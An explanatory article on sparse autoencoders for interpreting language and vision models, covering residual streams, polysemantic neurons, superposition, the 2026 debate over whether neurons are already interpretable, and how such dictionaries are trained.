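# Sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in language, vision and time series models

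## What activations are and why single neurons were hard to read

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a much larger one. The larger network produces long lists of numbers as it runs, and the sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can name, such as text in French or the snout of a dog. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained network's numbers to work out what it computes. Researchers began using it on language models in 2023 and on vision models soon afterwards. In 2026 they began trying it on models of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart traces or electricity demand.

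The larger network is usually a foundation model, which its developer trains on broad data and people then reuse for many tasks. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies incoming values by, until its predictions are good. Nobody records what each weight is for. When the trained model runs, its weights stay fixed, and it uses them to compute further numbers, called activations, that differ from one input to the next. Sparse autoencoders work on these activations.

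### One phrase through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that repeats the same kind of block many times. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) follows the phrase "Data visualization empowers" through GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model. The first step splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and single characters. This phrase becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers".

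A lookup table then supplies a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. The list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2 and can have tens of thousands in large models. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that word order is not lost. The four vectors then go through a stack of blocks, twelve in the smallest GPT-2, each containing two layers. For every token, the attention layer computes how relevant each earlier token is and brings over information from the relevant ones. The token "powers" on its own could belong to a sentence about politics or electricity, and attention can use the preceding "em" to change its vector. The second layer, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately.

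Neither layer replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If x₀ is the vector that enters the first block, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, then after two blocks the stream holds

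x₂ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

and so on up the stack. The stream does no processing of its own. It is the channel through which the layers communicate, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless some layer subtracts it again. After the last block the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program selects one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

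An activation vector is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. Taking the residual stream after each of the twelve blocks gives a total of 48 activation vectors for the three-word phrase above. Each vector has 768 numbers, which makes nearly 37,000 numbers in all.

Neurons sit inside the MLP layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function that brings most of the negative sums to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number. The layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds the results to the stream. As Elhage and colleagues note, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 3,072 neurons per layer.

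A vision transformer processes images in much the same way. It cuts the image into a grid of square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model multiplies the colour values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a position vector. The patches then pass through the blocks as tokens do, except that each patch can usually draw on all the others, not just earlier ones. Many time series models do the same with short segments of measurements.

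### Directions, dot products and cosine similarity

We can think of an activation vector as an arrow in a space with one axis for each number in the vector. We can't draw 768 axes, but the arithmetic is the same with two.

Suppose a layer holds just two numbers, and for some input they are x = (3, 4). Drawn as an arrow, x has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. A direction is an arrow of length 1, such as u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of x and u is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. It measures how far x extends along u. For the direction v = (0.8, −0.6), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so x is perpendicular to v and has no component along it. For the direction (1, 0), the dot product is 3, the first entry of x. Reading one entry of a vector is therefore the same as taking its dot product with the direction of one axis.

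Cosine similarity is the dot product of two arrows divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Between x and u it is 5 / (5 × 1) = 1, and between x and the first axis it is 3 / 5 = 0.6. If x doubles to (6, 8), both dot products double but the cosines don't change. Researchers use the dot product to measure how strongly something is present in an activation vector, and cosine similarity to check whether two directions are nearly the same.

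A feature here is a property of the input that the model is supposed to represent, and the usual guess is that the model represents it as a direction in its activations. It is less obvious which directions to look at. There is no reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. That made neurons the natural place to look for axes that line up with concepts.

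### The neuron for cats and cars

The most determined attempt to read a network neuron by neuron was made on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. It is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the image, and each "neuron" is one such grid applied at every position. The online journal Distill put the number of distinct neurons at around 10,000 and described a plan to go through them one at a time, trying to understand each neuron and its connections.

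Much of this worked. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, it gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also used their understanding of how a curve detector worked to set its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. In a later layer, they found a car neuron whose weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In cases like this, researchers can interpret a weight because they can interpret both of the neurons it connects.

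Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, by contrast, responds to both animals and cars. *Zoom In* took this example from an earlier article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), which explains how to generate a picture that activates a neuron. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. A single picture may show only one of the things that activate the neuron, so the article adds a term that pushes several pictures to differ from one another. For unit 55, these pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* lists cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

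Olah and colleagues reject the idea that unit 55 responds to a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, such as a resemblance between two eyes above a nose and two headlights above a grille. The generated images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the label can depend on what one chooses to count as a single concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For example, *Feature Visualization* also shows a neuron that responds to many kinds of ball, and few people would call it polysemantic, though the balls look quite different. But cats and cars are hard to bring under any concept that a person would recognise. The *Feature Visualization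 — Appendix* shows another neuron that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, and describes the pictures for the last layer as mostly nonsensical collages.

Because of polysemanticity, a high activation no longer identifies what is in the picture. Connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings. The single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between meanings, so no one can examine each relation separately. A third neuron of the same kind raises the number of combinations to 125. The original plan was to understand the parts of the network and then follow the connections between them, which required each part to have one meaning. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which returned to the same network with sparse autoencoders,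 calls polysemantic neurons a roadblock for that project.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two measurements from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the human rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a separate OpenAI project, which used a language model to write explanations of neurons, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two more reasons researchers moved away from neurons: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

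Olah and colleagues' explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. That explanation is now disputed. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has since argued that the field misread the cat and car evidence, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. For several years, though, most of the field concluded that it should study other directions instead of neurons.

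A two-neuron example shows why that might help. In such a layer, a cat's face might produce the activations (0.8, 0.6) and the front of a car (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron gives 0.8 in both cases, so it looks polysemantic. The dot product with the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 1 for the cat and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for the car. This separates the two cases, but the car's value is not zero because the two directions are not perpendicular.

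In a real layer, unlike in the toy case, the right direction is not known in advance, and there are infinitely many to choose from. *Feature Visualization* reports that randomly chosen directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do, and adds that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". A sparse autoencoder is a proposed way to select them automatically from the activations alone, without a predefined list of concepts.

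### What has to be true for the method to work

The case for sparse autoencoders is a chain of six claims.

1. Activations are sparse sums of directions. Out of a very large set of possible features, only a few are present in any one input, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.
2. A trained dictionary finds these directions.
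3. People can name them, and the names hold up on inputs that nobody looked at when choosing them.
4. The model uses them. If a researcher removes or strengthens one, the output changes in the way that its name would suggest.
5. They do not depend on accidents of training, such as the random numbers from which the sparse autoencoder started.
6. They are worth having, because they make possible something that simpler and cheaper methods do not.

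Evidence for one of these does not by itself establish another. A dictionary can reproduce activations accurately using directions that no one can interpret. A direction that is active on every mention of Paris and on nothing else is easy to name, but it can still have no effect on the model's later layers. Two training runs on the same activations might each produce a dictionary full of nameable directions, but if the directions differed between runs, it would be odd to say that either run had discovered the model's own concepts.

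The last claim is also partly independent of the others. An engineer who wants to know whether a model represents some property can collect labelled examples and train a simple classifier on the activations, without a dictionary. If that works better, a sparse autoencoder may still describe the network faithfully, but the engineer has little reason to use one. A dictionary that varies from run to run could still be useful by revealing a pattern that nobody had thought to label, as long as someone then checked the pattern by other means.

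## The assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions

The first of the six claims is about the large model itself, before anyone trains a sparse autoencoder on it. For an activation vector x, it has the form

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each of the m features has a fixed direction aᵢ and a strength zᵢ that changes with the input. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. A token in a French recipe might have non-zero strengths for French text, cooking and a few dozen other features, and zero for many thousands more.

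Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis because features combine only by scaling and addition. If it is true, adding more of a feature's direction to x should make the model behave as if the feature were stronger.

Superposition is a separate claim, that a model represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another. A model with d features or fewer can give each one a perpendicular direction, so the linear representation hypothesis can hold without superposition. If the number of features, m, is greater than d, some of their directions have to overlap.

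Papers often treat the two as one hypothesis. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, for example, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) give the combined hypothesis three conditions: many more directions than dimensions, little overlap between any two directions, and few directions with non-zero strength in any one activation. They add that meeting all three does not guarantee that people will recognise a dictionary's concepts.

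A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that there is superposition. Suppose a cat's face produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) in a layer of two neurons, and a car produces (0.6, −0.8). The first neuron responds to both. But the two directions are perpendicular, since their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the layer has no more features than dimensions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The others are features the model represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations that have no separate features.

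### Three features in two dimensions

A simple example of superposition has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, we take the dot product of x with its direction and then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features active at strength 1 | Dot products with a₁, a₂, a₃ | After the ReLU |
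|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a₁ and a₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a₁, a₂ and a₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the two false readings and the result is exact. With two, each feature halves the other's reading, so the reading for a₁ is 0.5, the same as if a₁ were active alone at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

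Three features fit into two dimensions as long as they seldom occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, an input that contains a₁ has about a 2% chance of also containing another feature that distorts the reading of a₁. The chance rises to 75% if each is present in half of all inputs.

Features interfere with each other much less in higher dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 (1/√768), positive or negative, so one active feature barely affects the measured strength of another. But the errors accumulate as more features become active. Fifty other features at strength 1 produce a typical error of about 0.25, and 768 of them produce an error as large as the signal.

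In compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, one can recover a long list of m numbers from a much shorter list of d measurements if only k of the m are non-zero and the measurement directions overlap little. The required d grows roughly in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of m, so a vector of a few thousand numbers could in principle hold a very large number of rare features.

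One classical version guarantees recovery of k active features if the largest overlap between any two directions is below 1/(2k − 1). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in its analysis. The largest overlap among the three directions above is 0.5, so the guarantee holds for one active feature but not for two.

It is a worst-case guarantee, and real dictionaries don't meet its conditions. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions. In any set of 32,768 directions in that space, at least one pair has an overlap of about 0.015 or more, which limits the guarantee to 34 active features. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of that size on the model, and these use 64 or more. Recovery often works well beyond the worst-case limit, but there is no proof that it does here. The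 theory also assumes the directions are known, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn them.

In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic tested whether training alone would produce superposition. Their toy networks compressed five input numbers into two and were trained to reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the end. Each input number stood for a feature, and the training loss weighted errors on the more important features more heavily. When all five features were present in every input, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so storing the extra features introduced some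 interference.

The experiment makes it plausible that networks learn superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. But the researchers built both conditions into the data, so toy networks can't show whether large trained models meet them.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Bhalla and colleagues show such an arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. A point on the circle needs two coordinates, and neither means much alone. For example, if Monday is at angle zero on a circle of radius 1 and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. We could instead give each day its own direction, but a list of seven separate features would leave out that Tuesday comes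 between Monday and Wednesday.

Bhalla and colleagues found many more shapes of this kind. They wrote sentences from templates in which only one value changed, such as a temperature, an age or a colour, and collected the activation vectors at layer 19. When they plotted the vectors along the directions in which they varied most, similar values lay next to each other on smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. The shapes also mattered to the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the next tokens changed smoothly.

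They therefore propose a more general equation, in which each term of the sum is a point on a curve or surface specific to one concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every such curve or surface is a straight ray from the origin. The general equation is still a sparse sum, but it no longer gives each concept a single direction, which is what would let a researcher read a dictionary entry by entry.

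A sparse autoencoder can still reproduce a curve. Each of its hidden units, called latents, has one direction in the dictionary. A small fixed group of latents can span the flat space that contains the whole curve, as two axes span a plane, or many latents can each cover a short stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Small groups spanning a whole shape appeared most clearly when the autoencoder used about four latents per input. With many more, redundant latents covered overlapping parts of each shape.

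None of the five sparse autoencoder designs tested on Llama-3.1-8B clearly found the compact solution, even among autoencoders that captured at least 85% of the variation in the activations. They needed far more latents to rebuild a manifold than it has dimensions. For the manifold of calendar years, most of the dictionaries contained some latents that fire on years with a particular final digit and others that carry information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" would be accurate for one of these latents, but it would describe only part of how the model represents a date. Two training runs could also divide the same circle at different points without either being wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that a model has one set of atomic features for every dictionary to find.

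Latents that represent parts of the same manifold can sometimes be grouped after training. Cosine similarity between dictionary directions was a poor guide to which latents belonged together, but statistics on which latents fire together worked better. Using these statistics, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the temperature and colour manifolds without labels. They also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the procedure as a workaround, because latents that respond to a mixture of things make the statistics less reliable.

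The features a dictionary finds also depend on the autoencoder's design. Hindupur and other researchers argued in 2025 that each design assumes a particular geometry of concepts. Suppose the weak and strong forms of some property lie on the same line, at (1, 0) and (3, 0). A latent with a threshold of 2 fires only for the strong form. A design that compares dot products and keeps only the largest will pick the same latent for both, because the ranking depends on angle, not length. In weekday plots by Bhalla and colleagues, designs that keep a fixed number of the largest values divided the space by angle, while the standard design divided it with straight cuts. Keeping a fixed number also makes the same number of latents active for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others.

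### Goodfire's case against superposition

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and disputes the evidence that first led researchers to superposition. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published it as a working hypothesis on 15 October 2026.

Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat and car neuron. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in it where a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Cammarata also argues that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in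 MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had rejected this kind of explanation.

The last layers of InceptionV1 had seemed hopeless to interpret, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The result for small networks is the most telling in the essay, because under superposition a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. The small networks instead had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car.

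Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who looked only at the end of training, the neuron would seem to respond to unrelated things.

Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the audit counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many of the weaker activations are included and on what counts as a single job.

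The companion study by Tigges and colleagues provides more systematic evidence from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced the circuits around individual neurons and found that most neurons have either a single role or one role whose effects far outweigh those of the others.

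AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A description can pass this test even if it is too broad. If a neuron fires only on mentions of Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would still distinguish its passages from random text, but it would wrongly include Utah. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. The simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, though only in the range where it fires strongly. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

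A study by Shone and Dunlap suggests one reason why neurons seemed less interpretable than they are. Earlier researchers mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. Judged only by the texts that make it fire, this neuron looks polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

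### The replies

Several researchers were unconvinced by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

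Other replies deal with the measurements. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend entirely on which texts it used. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, strange tokens, system prompts, attempts to break the model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

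The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. Within each of four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 to 286,000, because the larger model has so many more. Whether these models count as clean depends on the purpose. A small share shows that most activations hardly matter to a given prediction, but explaining that prediction still requires accounting for all the neurons that matter.

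inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model alone, a shared expert that processes every token. Once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12% to stay within the same limit.

Using a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that expert neurons are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. In two models that inneratom-ai examined, much of this difference seemed to come from the router, which grouped similar tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't run that check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata audited a dense model, Qwen3-32B, so the evidence for readable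 neurons doesn't come only from mixture-of-experts models.

### From neurons to the residual stream

Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, researchers often train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which has no neurons. In theory, the residual stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, so they can't take the place of neurons, although Anthropic notes in its summary of a 2023 paper that trained models don't fully match this theory.

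If every neuron had exactly one meaning, different from all the others, the MLP layers would not need superposition, but the residual stream still would. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), so the output of an MLP layer is already a sum of directions multiplied by strengths, apart from any constant term. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons across its twelve layers, all adding to a stream of 768 numbers. With a different meaning for each neuron, the stream would have to carry far more features than it has dimensions.

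A dictionary trained on the stream would not necessarily find the neurons. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, or some 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. That is far too many to recover by compressed sensing from a stream of 5,376 numbers. If the stream is a sparse sum, its terms must be coarser than single neurons, perhaps directions to which many neurons contribute. Attention layers also add to the stream, and they have no neurons in this sense. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

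Researchers could avoid analyzing the stream by tracing influence from neuron to neuron. Arora and colleagues do this with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in one neuron would alter the output. This approach would make sparse autoencoders less necessary, but it would not disprove the assumption that the stream's activations are sparse sums of directions. Researchers usually test that assumption indirectly, by training a dictionary that can only produce sparse sums and measuring how much of the stream it fails to reproduce.

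## How a sparse autoencoder is trained on residual-stream activations

Training such a dictionary requires working out which directions belong in it and which of them are active in any given vector. Either is fairly easy to find once the other is known. Neuroscientists and engineers had studied this problem for some 25 years before anyone applied dictionary learning, as the field is called, to language models. They usually solved it by alternating between updating the directions and updating the activations.

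### Searching for the active directions

The best-known early example is Olshausen and Field's 1996 vision paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They cut 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest and looked for 192 patterns that could rebuild any patch when added together at different strengths. Their cost function was the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty that grew with the strengths. For each patch, the program kept the patterns fixed and searched for the strengths with the lowest cost. After every hundred patches, it adjusted the patterns slightly. By about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale, much like the stimuli that drive cells in the first visual area of the brain. The program also recovered the components of artificial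 images built from known sparse components.

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) turned the alternation into one of the standard algorithms. It first approximates each data vector by combining a few directions from the current dictionary. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so in practice people use shortcuts such as matching pursuit, which picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that component from the vector, and repeats on the remainder. K-SVD then updates the dictionary one direction at a time. For each direction, it takes the vectors that use it, subtracts what all the other directions contribute, and replaces the direction with the one that best fits what is left.

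Matching pursuit gets close to the true strengths in the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees. There, a₁ and a₂ were both active at strength 1, but their dot products with x were only 0.5 each. Matching pursuit first gives a₁ a strength of 0.5 and subtracts 0.5a₁ from x. The dot product of the remainder with a₂ is 0.75, so a₂ gets a strength of 0.75. After 0.75a₂ is subtracted, the dot product with a₁ is 0.375, which is added to a₁'s strength. The next round adds 0.19 to a₂. After these four rounds the strengths are 0.88 and 0.94, and more rounds bring both as close to 1 as we like.

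### Why a single pass replaced the search

The search has to start again for every vector, and a language model produces a vector for each token at each layer. Earlier versions of K-SVD had handled tens of thousands of vectors with a few hundred dimensions, according to *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used 8 billion vectors from a one-layer language model. They tried several of the classical methods before choosing a sparse autoencoder, which replaces the search with an encoder, a learned function that computes all the strengths in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, meaning that most of the computation goes into training the encoder once, and each new vector then needs very little.

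Bricken and colleagues also had a more principled reason for using a one-pass encoder. A powerful search might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model itself cannot extract. A one-pass encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the features it can extract should be closer to those the model can extract.

However, the one-pass encoder is less accurate than a search. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that it can't recover some sparse codes that a search could. The plane example shows why. To read the strength of a₁, the encoder takes the dot product of x with some weight vector w, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The output should be 1 for both a₁ and a₁ + a₂, so w must be perpendicular to a₂ and, by the same argument, to a₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular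 to both, and with w = 0 the encoder would give the same output for every input.

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, more complex encoders inferred the codes considerably better with little extra computation. On GPT-2 activations, an encoder with an additional layer also produced more interpretable features. This is some evidence against the worry that stronger encoders find features that are irrelevant to the model, although a feature can be easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it.

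Speed is also a weaker argument for sparse autoencoders than it used to be. Valentin and colleagues rewrote K-SVD to handle millions of vectors with thousands of dimensions, which cut its running time from weeks to minutes. Its results were competitive with those of sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for these dictionaries. Valentin and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem. That seems right, but both methods model activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, so both will go wrong if activations don't have that structure.

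### Collecting the activations

Researchers first choose where in the model to collect activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through the smallest GPT-2. They wanted a layer late enough to hold many features, but not so late that it is specialised for predicting the next token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave an early recipe for training on the residual stream in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, working mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues trained on MLP neurons instead.

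The next step is to run a large amount of text through the model, with its weights frozen, and record the activation vector for each token. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages and kept 250 vectors from each, 10 billion in all. At 512 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, that would take about 10 terabytes. The choice of text matters because nothing in training leads the dictionary to include a direction for something that never appears in the text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained *Gemma Scope 2*, a suite of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, on activations from text like Gemma 3's training data. For the chat versions of the models, they continued training the same autoencoders on conversations.

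The vectors then have to be shuffled so that each training batch mixes vectors from many passages. If a batch came entirely from an article on tax law, the update would pull the whole dictionary towards tax law. Batches range from 4,096 vectors in Gemma Scope 2 to 131,072 in most of the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Activation vectors can be hundreds of times longer in one layer than in another. Without rescaling, this would change the size of the reconstruction error, and therefore the balance between accuracy and sparsity. McDougall and colleagues divide all the vectors from a layer by one constant, chosen so that their mean squared length is 1. Gao and colleagues instead rescale each vector separately to length 1. This gives all tokens equal weight but discards any information in the differences in vector length.

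### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector x and a dictionary of n latents, the standard design of 2023 computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder, in the first line, subtracts a learned vector b_pre from x. This vector starts out near the centre of the data, so the latents only need to represent how x differs from a typical activation. The encoder then takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix W_enc, adds a constant for each latent from b_enc, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If a latent's constant is negative, the dot product must exceed the constant's absolute value for the latent to be active. The output, z, is a list of n activations, most of them zero.

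The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_pre back. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use two latents for each coordinate of x, one for positive values and one for negative values, and copy every vector exactly without learning anything from the data.

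The training loss penalises the sum of the latent activations, which falls steadily as an activation shrinks and so gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Penalising the number of active latents would match the meaning of sparsity more directly, but a slight change to an activation of 0.7 leaves that number unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Dictionaries vary greatly in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a dictionary of 32,768 latents needs about 50 million weights. Training often takes billions of tokens. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used 2 billion for one small model and 4 billion for another, with 64 active latents per token. In Gemma Scope 2, the target is between 10 and 150 active latents.

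### Updating the weights

After each batch, the Adam optimiser changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues did this a million times, with 8,192 vectors in each batch.

Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training could therefore shrink the penalty toward zero without making the activations any sparser. The usual fix is to rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each update. Bricken and colleagues also removed the part of each gradient that would only change a direction's length, since the rescaling would undo it, and found that this lowered the loss slightly.

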